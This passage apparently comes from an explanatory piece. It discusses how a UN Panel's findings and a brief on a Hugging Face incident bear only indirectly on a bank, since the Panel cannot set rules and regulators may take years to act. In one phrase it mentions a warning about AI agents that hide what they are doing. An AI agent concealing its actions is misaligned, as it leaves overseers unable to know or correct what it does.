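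The UN Panel's findings affect the bank least directly. The bank's security staff can read the free brief on the Hugging Face incident, and its warning about agents that hide what they are doing might make them more careful. But the Panel writes for governments and is not allowed to tell anyone what to do. The bank would have to act on the warning only if a government or financial regulator turned it into a rule. That could easily take years, and by then the bank will probably have replaced the model.
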